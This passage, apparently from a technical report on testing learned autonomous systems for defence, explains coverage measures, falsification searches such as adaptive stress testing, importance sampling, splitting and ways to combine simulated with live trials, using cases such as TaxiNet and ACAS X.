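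The two kinds of measure can also be used together. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) combines dataset comparison with metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart. According to its title, this improved the coverage measures' ability to anticipate classification errors.

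A feature space can reveal untested conditions that nobody listed as factors, such as an unusual pattern of shadows. But it depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. If a classifier was never trained on pictures of snow, its network may place them next to pictures of pale sand, and the measure will count the snowy pictures as covered by the desert ones. A gap in a space with hundreds of coordinates is also hard to turn into an instruction for a test team. Engineers may be able to do no more than show the team the operational pictures closest to the gap and ask what those pictures have in common.

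### What a coverage figure can support

In his slides on combinatorial coverage, Kuhn treats tested combinations as ones for which the code works and untested ones as the place to look for problems. Untested combinations are also the place to look with learned components, but one passed test does not show that a learned component works for that combination, because it may pass once in snow at dusk and fail on the next snowy evening. Simulation adds another weakness because coverage is counted from the labels in the scenario file. A run marked "snow" counts in full even if the simulated snow looks nothing like real snow to the classifier.

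A coverage percentage can also hide important gaps. Two classifiers may each have been tested on 95% of the 720 pairs, which leaves 36 untested. For one classifier, these may be unusual combinations such as fast vehicles in heavy traffic, while for the other they may include snow at night. A commander about to deploy in winter needs the list of missing pairs, along with the factors and levels that the testers chose. The commander can then ask for more tests or avoid using the classifier in the untested conditions. Even if the classifier succeeded on all 720 pairs, the results would not show how often it will fail.

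## Searching for failures in simulation

In a search, an algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, so the runs gradually concentrate on conditions in which the component performs poorly. Testers who plan for coverage, by contrast, usually choose all their scenarios before the first run.

Random testing wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. Suppose the flying policy collides with its opponent only if the radar loses the target, the wind shifts and the opponent reverses its turn, all within a few seconds. If each event has an independent 1% chance, all three occur together about once in a million runs. A laboratory that completes 1,440 missions a day would need almost two years for a million runs. But suppose the aircraft pass a little closer each time one more of the events is present. An algorithm can then find one event, keep it, and look for the next.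 This takes about 100 runs per event, or 300 in total, which the laboratory could finish in five hours. If the first two events don't change the distance, however, the algorithm does no better than random testing.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating the probability requires a statistical correction because the search is designed to pick bad conditions. The survey's algorithms treat the system as a black box, so testers can use them on a contractor's program without access to its internals. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and probability estimation before formal methods.

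### Minimising the margin to failure

A scoring rule that returns only success or failure gives the algorithm little guidance. It needs a number that shows how close each run came to failing. If the policy must never come within 150 metres of the opponent, and d(t) is the distance at time t, the margin is

ρ = min d(t) − 150

If the rule requires a separation of at least 150 metres, a run with a closest approach of 400 metres has a margin of 250 metres, and a run with a closest approach of 160 metres has a margin of 10. Both are successes, but the second is a much better place to start looking for a failure. A negative margin means the policy has broken the rule. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes the search as an optimisation problem, in which this margin, called robustness, can be the quantity to minimise.

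When there are several rules, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins, provided they are on comparable scales. Suppose the policy finishes 100 seconds before its eight-minute limit and stays 120 metres outside the separation limit. Seconds and metres can't be compared directly, but dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.21 for time and 0.8 for distance, so the policy came closer to breaking the time limit.

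Bayesian optimisation is useful when each run is slow. The algorithm fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins measured so far. For an untried scenario x, the surrogate predicts a margin μ(x) with a standard deviation σ(x). A common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x)

where κ determines how much the algorithm favours uncertain scenarios. With κ at 2, a scenario with a predicted margin of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 5 scores 40. Another with a predicted margin of 90 and a standard deviation of 40 scores 10, so the algorithm runs it first. If the measured margin turns out to be 95, little uncertainty remains there and the algorithm moves on to the other scenario.

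This works best when there are few adjustable conditions and the margin changes smoothly, but a learned component's margin may not change smoothly. For a classifier, testers can at least use a margin that is more informative than right or wrong, such as the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

### Finding the causes in a learned taxiing system

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to test TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a DARPA project. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's position and angle relative to the runway's centreline, and a hand-written controller steers. Boeing did not tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance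 where the gaps in those images were.

The researchers ran TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator and varied six conditions: position along and across the runway, heading, clouds, rain and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. Within 10 seconds it had to come within 1.5 metres and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. If e(t) is the distance from the centreline, the margin is

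ρ = max (s ≤ 10) min (t ≥ s) [1.5 − |e(t)|]

The inner part finds the worst moment after time s, and the outer part picks the most favourable s in the first 10 seconds.

Failures were easy to find. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. The roughly 1,800 failures were too many for engineers to study individually, and many stemmed from the same few faults. VerifAI can group failures automatically, but with only six conditions, the researchers could find patterns by plotting the margin against each one.

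TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off the runway around an intersection where the usual markings were obscured. More surprisingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and suspected that it was causing the errors. They ran two experiments that would be impossible on a real runway. In one, they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. In the other, they reran the failures they had found, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller.

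The researchers then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random sample | 82% | 3.9% |
| New sample, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

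The last version did better at the intersection but worse than the other new versions over the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training the network that had 82% success. Additional images of the intersection lowered its success to 73%, while additional images of all kinds raised it to 85%. Training on failures can therefore make a component worse, so testers have to rerun the old scenarios as well as the failed ones. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system. The improvement might also be smaller with a real camera, because the new training images and the tests came from the same simulator.

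VerifAI can also learn where failures are concentrated. The cross-entropy method generates a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest margins, adjusts the probabilities to make similar scenarios more common, and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained network, the method assigned 79% of the probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, next to the intersection, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. This is efficient for studying one fault but leaves few runs for finding others. Testers who want more varied failures have to exclude the region they already know about and restart the search.

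### Adaptive stress testing

The worst failure may be very unlikely. For example, an algorithm with complete control of the other aircraft can usually cause a collision by making that aircraft swerve at the last moment, but this reveals little about the policy being tested. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure.

It treats everything random in the simulation as a series of disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and other pilots' manoeuvres. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the objective is to choose the disturbances that maximise

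p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

subject to the run ending in failure. Suppose one path needs ten slightly unlucky gusts, each with a probability of 0.5. Its probability is about 0.001. Another path consists of nine ordinary gusts with a probability of 0.9 each and one freak gust with a probability of 0.0001, which gives about 0.00004. The first path is about 25 times more likely, so it is the more useful one to show an engineer.

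Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, solve this problem with reinforcement learning, but the learning algorithm trains an opponent for the system, which itself stays unchanged. The reward is

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end
- a large constant if the run ends in failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the reward favours likely paths. The constant must be large enough that a likely run without a failure never gets a higher reward than an unlikely run with one.

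The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The prototypes were sealed programs that did not reveal their internal state, so the algorithm could not choose gusts or manoeuvres directly. Instead, it chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, a method that *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) also describes. By repeating a sequence of seeds, the algorithm can recreate a situation and try a different continuation from there.

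The possible continuations form a tree, and a method called Monte Carlo tree search decides which branch to explore. From each point it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed, and c is a constant. After 100 visits, a seed tried five times gets a bonus of 0.96c, while one tried 50 times gets only 0.30c. The bonus stops the algorithm from settling too early on the first promising branch.

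### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They started 100 encounters between two aircraft from positions based on American radar data and ran up to 2,000 simulations of each. The algorithm could vary how the pilots flew before they responded to the system, and some aspects of how they flew afterwards. It found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found them in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

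The algorithm had 2,000 attempts to make each encounter go wrong, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In an ordinary simulation of almost six million encounters, a later version of the tested system had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%.

The most useful result came from encounters with three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction to climb. They kept approaching each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

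Other failures were less plausible. In some, pilots manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other one just before they passed. Real pilots would have received an earlier warning about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out, so these cases are even rarer in reality than in the model. The "most likely" failure is only as realistic as the probabilities in the simulation, and it may not belong to the most common kind of failure. A single path with a probability of one in a million is less likely than a failure with a thousand variants, each with a probability of one in ten million, since these add up to one in ten thousand.

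The probabilities are a bigger problem for military testers, because engineers can measure gusts and sensor noise but not an enemy pilot's future choices. A sensible compromise would be to use probabilities for the weather and sensors, and let the algorithm choose any manoeuvre that the enemy aircraft can physically perform.

Lee and colleagues also compared two systems by running them side by side and rewarding the search when one failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-reward paths from each. In 28 of these paths, ACAS X had a near-collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The 28 came from only ten starting situations, so some were probably variants of each other. In the reverse comparison, TCAS failed and ACAS X did not on 39 paths from 22 starting situations. Testers could use the same method to look for failures in a retrained policy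 that the old version avoided.

### Searching for boundaries

A boundary search looks for scenarios where a small change sharply alters the result. Live tests are most informative in these scenarios, as they were for the flying policy against turns of about 5.5 g.

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) from Johns Hopkins APL, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. RAPT chooses the next scenario by a score that combines how steeply the model predicts performance will change there with how uncertain the model is. The tool would keep sampling the first boundary it found if it used steepness alone, and would spread its runs evenly over the whole space if it used uncertainty alone.

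After the search, RAPT groups scenarios that lie close together and have similar results. It then pairs each scenario with its nearest neighbour in a group with a different result. If the two are close enough, the boundary must lie between them. A test team can also avoid duplicates by picking one or two scenarios from each boundary rather than hundreds from the same one.

The team demonstrated the tool on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a goal across a two-kilometre area and return before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, and the search varied the six coordinates of their positions. The vehicle's navigation was hand-written and deliberately simple, so that the search would have boundaries to find. For each run, the team recorded whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it returned.

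The published performance figures come from mathematical functions with known boundaries, not from the vehicle. The search covered nearly the whole boundary of these functions with fewer than half the runs a Latin hypercube needed. Mullins and colleagues also tested the grouping step separately. One method correctly identified 87.7% of the samples near a boundary when given 5,000 evenly spread samples of a two-dimensional function with sharp steps, but only 60.5% when given 15,000 samples of a three-dimensional version. The tool may therefore miss much of the boundary when scenarios have dozens of conditions.

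Randomness also makes the task harder. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) list uncertain sensors, changing surroundings and random elements in the vehicle's decisions as causes of large variations in performance. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of runs throughout a region. Two neighbouring runs will have different results 18% of the time, and the tool may report a boundary that does not exist. If testers run each scenario ten times and require at least five failures before calling it bad, the chance of wrongly calling it bad falls to about 0.2% per scenario.

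*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation, reports that naval test facilities used RAPT to find conditions that cause faults in the safety behaviour of underwater vehicles, and that it helped testers develop field tests.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search can exploit a simulator's mistakes for the same reason that training can. For example, if the simulated radar loses targets in rain more often than the real one does, an algorithm that minimises the margin will probably generate rainy scenarios. Engineers may then spend weeks repairing a fault that the real aircraft does not have. The algorithm will also avoid conditions in which the simulator overstates performance, even if the real component fails there.

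Replaying the failures in a second simulator takes little effort and helps identify which are real. Suppose a search produces 200 failures, of which 80 are real and 120 exist only in simulation. If the second simulator reproduces 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false ones, 84 failures remain, and 72 of them are real. The share of real failures rises from 40% to 86%, but the check misses eight real failures, so it is better to investigate the confirmed failures first and keep the others on a list. The check helps less if both simulators use the same faulty model.

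Live replay is more convincing and much more expensive. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it with a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. The car turned right while the pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far it walked before stopping and how long it hesitated. The car came too close to the pedestrian in about 2% of 1,294 simulated cases. They chose two of these failures, three cases near the failures and two clearly safe ones, and ran them 23 times on the real test track that the simulator had modelled.

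| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests. Five of the eight runs of simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe, including one collision with the dummy, compared with 6.7% of the other runs. With only eight runs, the 95% interval for the 62.5% figure is about 24% to 91%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all eight runs came from two cases.

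The individual distances matched less well. In one run of a supposedly safe case, the car's centre came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The researchers list possible causes, including positioning errors, simplified vehicle physics, differences in the sensor data and different computer hardware. They also had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Even identical simulations gave somewhat different paths, because the car's software or its connection to the simulator behaved differently between runs.

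Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half-day for about 25 runs. The researchers also left out one group of simulated failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. Replaying an air-combat failure live would be harder because it might require a near collision. A test team could fly the real aircraft against a simulated opponent, or keep two real aircraft farther apart and check whether the policy makes the same wrong turn. Civil aviation developers also fly scripted encounters, partly to validate the simulation tools, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

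### When a search finds nothing

The search for failures in ACAS X found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether near-collisions were impossible from those starting positions or the algorithm missed them. Testers also cannot put 2,000 failure-free search runs into the formula for failure-free trials, because the runs were not a random sample of the conditions in service.

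Repeating the search with different random seeds helps a little. If one search has a 30% chance of finding a certain failure, ten independent searches have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But testers don't know the chance for a single search beforehand. They can check the search by planting known faults in a copy of the policy and counting how many the search finds. A search that misses half of them provides little reassurance, and even one that finds them all might miss other kinds of faults.

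Khandait (2022) presents Part-X, a method that gives a more informative answer. It divides the range of conditions into regions as it samples them and estimates the probability of failure in each. Testers can see which regions the method classifies as safe and where there is too little information to tell. These estimates still rely on a statistical model of how results vary between the runs. Formal verification can prove that failures are absent, but Lee and colleagues note that it is difficult to apply to large systems and that engineers often have to simplify the system or test only parts of it.

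### A proposal to adapt a car-testing tool for drones

In August 2026, the German research institute fortiss proposed adapting OpenSBT, its open-source search tool for automated driving, to military drones. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, report that engineers have validated the tool on automatic emergency braking in two simulators, one of them with the car-parts maker DENSO. Related work used several simulators together to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. For drones, fortiss would replace braking distance with objectives for navigation or target identification, and search for failures under jamming (drowning out a signal) and spoofing (sending a false one). The institute lists tests with jamming, spoofing and loss of sensors as next steps.

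Sofia and colleagues call the search mechanism directly transferable. This is plausible for the algorithm, which needs only adjustable conditions and a margin, but the rest of the test would take considerable work to adapt. A powerful enough jammer can defeat any drone that depends on satellite navigation, so a search with no limit on power would produce only trivial failures. Testers could instead look for the weakest jammer, or the one farthest away, that pushes the drone off its route by more than a set distance. They would also not have to guess how likely the enemy is to use jamming. But the result would depend on how accurately the simulator represents the drone's receiver under jamming, and there is no reason for a model built for emergency braking to include that.

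## Estimating failure rates from simulated and live trials

A search may find that the flying policy collides with its opponent when a gust coincides with a lost radar track, but it cannot show how often this will happen in service. To estimate the real failure rate R, testers have to account for both the sampling error in their estimate of the simulated failure rate S and the simulation error, R − S. Choosing simulated runs well reduces only the sampling error.

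### Plain random sampling

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random, in the proportions that testers expect in service, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the failure probability is p and the n runs are independent, the result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error e. For small p,

e ≈ 1/√(np), so n ≈ 1/(pe²)

Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. These would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The 10% is one standard deviation, so a 95% interval extends about 20% to either side of the estimate.

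Running 10 million missions would take about 17 hours with the 2,000 copies of the fast intercept simulation, but 19 years in the laboratory with ten real flight computers. The failure-free formula would require only 300,000 runs, but it gives an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur in service, then give each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in service and q(x) the probability with which the testers run it. Their estimate of S is

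(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Suppose that ice forms on one mission in 1,000, and that the simulated policy fails on 1% of those missions and on no others. S is then one in 100,000. The testers make ice form in half of their runs, so each icing run has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Out of 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have ice and 100 of those fail. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or one in 100,000, which equals S. The relative error is again about 10%, because the estimate depends on about 100 failures, but the testers needed only 1/500 as many runs.

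The policy may also have a fault that the testers do not know about. If dust storms occur on one mission in 10,000 and the policy fails on half of those missions, S rises to six in 100,000. The testers can expect one dust storm among the 10,000 runs without ice, and there is a 61% chance that they see no dust failure. They will then report a rate of one in 100,000 with an error of 10%, which is one-sixth of the true rate. If one dust failure occurs, it has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of an icing failure, and the estimate jumps to 11 in 100,000. The estimate would be right on average over many test campaigns, but a programme runs only one. If the testers had made ice form in every run, no number of runs would have revealed the dust problem.

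The method therefore works best when testers already know roughly where the failures are. Coverage tests and searches can help locate them. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate model to choose q, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method for systems with several separate failure regions, such as ice and dust. Neither approach can rule out a failure region far from all the early runs.

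Testers might prefer an interval that is valid however unevenly the failures are distributed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees of this kind for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees can be very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to derive them, gives a bound that depends on the largest possible weight, which is about 2 in the example. With 20,000 runs, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 1.9 percentage points of S. That bound is valid but too wide to be useful for a rate of a few in 100,000.

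### Long missions and the driving results

Importance sampling also becomes harder as missions get longer, because a mission's weight is the product of the weights of all its chance events. If testers change the odds slightly at every step, so that each step has a weight of 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the average squared weight after T steps is 1.01ᵀ. When the altered events have no effect on the failure, the weighting multiplies the number of runs required by this factor, which is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes the same problem in driving tests, where widely varying weights can make importance sampling severely inefficient. Many existing methods therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

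The best-known solution to this problem also comes from self-driving cars. In 2023, engineers reported training simulated drivers to make dangerous moves. Only selected drivers did so, at selected moments, and the rest drove normally, so most steps kept a weight of 1. On a simulated two-lane highway, about one test in 300 ended in a crash, compared with one in six million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the engineers needed an average of about 91,000 tests to reach their chosen precision, an interval of 30% on either side of the estimate. Plain sampling needed 190 million tests, about 2,100 times as many.

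They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and claimed this was around 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The figure they compared against, more than 20 million ordinary tests per track, must have been calculated, since nobody could drive that many. The tests mainly varied the other vehicles and the road layout, and left the weather for later work.

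*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same principle to estimate crash rates at Mcity, one of the two tracks. The paper first checks that its simulated ordinary traffic produces realistic crash rates and types of crash. This matters because the weights adjust the results to match the simulator's version of ordinary traffic, which may differ from how people drive.

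Most of these methods were developed on fairly simple research software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two of them, adaptive stress testing and a newer method that generates failures with a diffusion model, to a commercial self-driving truck. Both found rare failures where plain random sampling found none. The study then looked for patterns in the simulated sensor noise shared by the failures, which should help engineers find the faulty part of the perception software. Testers still need the weights to turn the failures into a rate.

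### Splitting

Splitting does not require testers to guess a good q. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose the policy fails if it comes within 150 metres of its opponent, and d is the closest approach. Then

S = P(d < 2000) × P(d < 1000 | d < 2000) × … × P(d < 150 | d < 250)

With intermediate levels at 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 metres, there are five factors. If each is 0.1, their product is one in 100,000.

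The testers start with 4,500 random missions and find that about 450 come within 2,000 metres. They discard the rest and copy these 450 until they have 4,500 again. Each copy restarts at the moment its aircraft crossed the 2,000-metre level, with new gusts and radar errors from then on. The testers count how many come within 1,000 metres, then repeat the procedure at smaller distances down to 150 metres. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies these steps to violations of traffic rules. Testers do not have to choose the levels beforehand. In the basic version in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), they fix the share of runs to discard, and the results determine the next level.

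Under ideal conditions, the relative error with K levels, a success rate of c at each level and N runs per level is

e ≈ √(K(1 − c)/(cN))

In the example, the estimated error is 10%, from 22,500 runs in total. The real error will be larger because copies of the same mission share their early history. The simulator also has to save and restore its complete state, including any information the policy has stored from earlier in the mission. If a contractor's sealed program doesn't allow this, testers can replay the same random seeds up to the crossing point, but this takes more computing time.

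Splitting needs a measure that worsens steadily as the system approaches failure. Distance works for many collisions, but a classifier that abruptly mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may give no such warning, so intermediate levels would not help find the failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes splitting as better at handling many varying conditions than methods that fit an explicit distribution. But in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests in industry, practitioners already using similar techniques named the large number of scenario dimensions as a key limitation.

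### Correcting the simulation with live trials

Everything so far estimates S, the failure rate in the simulation. To estimate R, testers can fly a modest number of live trials, reproduce each one in the simulation, and use the pairs to correct the estimate from a much larger set of simulated runs.

Suppose the policy flies 100 live intercepts in conditions drawn at random, and the team simulates the same 100 conditions:

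| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live flight succeeds | 78 | 2 |
| Live flight fails | 6 | 14 |

The policy succeeds in 80 of 100 live flights and in 84 of 100 simulated flights under the same conditions. In a million more simulated flights, with conditions drawn from the same distribution, it succeeds 90% of the time. The 100 conditions therefore happened to be harder than average, at least in simulation, and the policy's live success rate across the whole distribution is probably a little higher than 80%.

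To adjust it, let Ȳ be the live average, Ḡ the average of the matching simulated runs and g the average over the million runs. The control-variate estimate is

Ȳ + β(g − Ḡ)

where β determines how much of the difference to pass on. With so many simulated runs, g has almost no sampling error. The variance with n live trials is then

[Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, G) + β² Var(G)]/n

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value, β = Cov(Y, G)/Var(G). If r is the correlation between the paired outcomes, r² = Cov(Y, G)²/(Var(Y) Var(G)), and substituting β back in leaves

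(1 − r²) Var(Y)/n

In the example, β is about 0.80 and r about 0.74. The estimate is 80 + 0.80 × 6, or about 85%, and its standard error falls from 4.0 percentage points to 2.7. The simulation's own figure of 90% was too high, but this did not harm the estimate. The method uses only the difference between g and Ḡ, so a simulation that always overstates success by the same amount would be as useful as an accurate one.

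Since the variance is proportional to 1/n, the same factor gives the saving in live trials:

| Correlation r | Remaining variance | Live trials equivalent to 100 without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of live trials needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%.

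*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on cars and a walking robot. With k extra simulated runs, the variance factor is 1 − r²k/(k + n), which approaches 1 − r² as k grows. The test of cars at intersections used 138 real drives, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 extra simulated runs. For the measured outcome, distance to the nearest vehicle, r was 0.995. Plain averaging would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision, almost six times as many. With unlimited simulation, this correlation would have reduced the number of real drives needed about a hundredfold, so the gain was limited by the small number of simulated runs.

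For the walking robot, by contrast, the correlation between speed errors in simulation and in reality was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, because they had to use 50 of their 200 pairs to train the model.

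### Prediction-powered inference

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the average over all simulated runs and adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the pairs. This fixes β at 1, so the estimate can be less precise than one from live trials alone. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally, the method helps only when r exceeds 0.5. However, fixing β let the team calculate confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

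The researchers tested two learned policies that controlled a robot arm, with 60 paired trials for each. Trials could score partial success, for example when the arm grasped an object but failed to release it properly. At correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 25% and 20%. Based on the factor 1 − r², the reductions would have been 52% and 35%, so small samples and a fixed β lowered the savings considerably. In another setting, where the correlation was about zero, simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. Even 50,000 simulated runs did not narrow the intervals beyond the limit set by the differences between real and simulated outcomes.

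Badithela and colleagues also warn that the usual control-variate intervals may contain the true value less often than they should when there are few live trials. In their experiments, adding simulated runs could make this worse. A programme should check such an interval before relying on it in a fielding decision, for example by using a second simulator in place of the real world.

Both methods depend on how the team chooses the live trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses prediction-powered inference for delicate robot tasks, draws one list of conditions and picks a uniformly random subset for real trials. Military test teams rarely choose at random. If the simulation's error is larger in bad weather, a correction based on paired simulated and live trials from good weather will be too small.

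### Correlation and rare failures

A fivefold reduction in live trials is valuable when a force wants to know whether the policy succeeds in 80% or 90% of intercepts. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the same reduction lowers the number of live trials from 10 million to 1.9 million, which would still take the 412th Test Wing 1,000 years.

If none of the 100 live flights fails, the correlation between simulated and live outcomes is undefined, because the live outcomes do not vary. Testers can instead use a continuous measure, such as the distance of closest approach, and may well find a correlation of 0.9. But almost all the pairs of simulated and live results will come from ordinary flights, for which the distance is easy to predict. A simulator without a proper model of ice could achieve this correlation and still be useless for the missions on which ice makes the policy fail.

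Calculating r separately for icing flights would expose the problem if there were enough such flights. With only five pairs, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss what matters most for safety. They suggest extending it to measures of the worst outcomes.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian statistics offer another way to combine simulated and live results. Testers express what they believe about the failure rate before the live trials as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with each result. For successes and failures, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which works like a record of earlier trials. If the prior is equivalent to a failures and b successes, and the live trials produce x failures in n flights, the updated average is

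(a + x)/(a + b + n)

The hard part is deciding how many live trials the simulated ones are worth. Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated missions and 4 of 20 live ones. If testers count each simulated mission as a live one, the estimated failure rate is (100 + 4)/(10,000 + 20), or about 1%. The live flights barely change the estimate, even though a policy with a 1% failure rate would fail four or more times in only about one of every 23,000 sets of 20 flights. If testers instead count the whole simulation as 20 live flights, the prior has 0.2 failures and 19.8 successes, and the estimate becomes (0.2 + 4)/(20 + 20), or 10.5%.

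Testers have to choose the discount by judging the simulation error, because the formula does not determine it. They should choose it before they see the live results and show how the answer changes with other choices. If the conflict is as strong as in the example, they should repair the simulation first.

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) defends the Bayesian approach for making prior assumptions explicit, and uses the updated belief about the rate of hazardous events to decide on further tests. It acknowledges that a 95% Bayesian interval does not necessarily contain the true rate 95% of the time. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics for testing autonomous systems and says that simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

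### When an enemy chooses the scenarios

All these estimates assume a distribution of scenarios. For driving, researchers can at least observe one. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from the largest study of everyday driving so that they resemble real traffic and include its most dangerous situations. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* notes that people might drive differently around a self-driving car, so even this distribution may shift once the new system is on the road.

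An enemy will behave differently, as in the camouflage netting example. Suppose the policy fails against 5% of opponents who dive and 0.01% of those who do not, and analysts expect 2% to dive. The weighted failure rate is about 0.11%, but it rises to 5% if every opponent dives. More runs would make the 0.11% estimate more precise, but they would not correct an error in the assumption that 2% will dive.

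Writing better scenarios by hand is unlikely to solve this. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, considers it infeasible to build representative defence scenarios manually, partly because of adversary behaviour. Extrapolating from past results has a similar weakness. The Department of Defense suggests fitting growth curves to a system's failures over time to predict when it will be good enough, but cautions that most such models do not account for changes in the environment.

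### Claims that remain defensible

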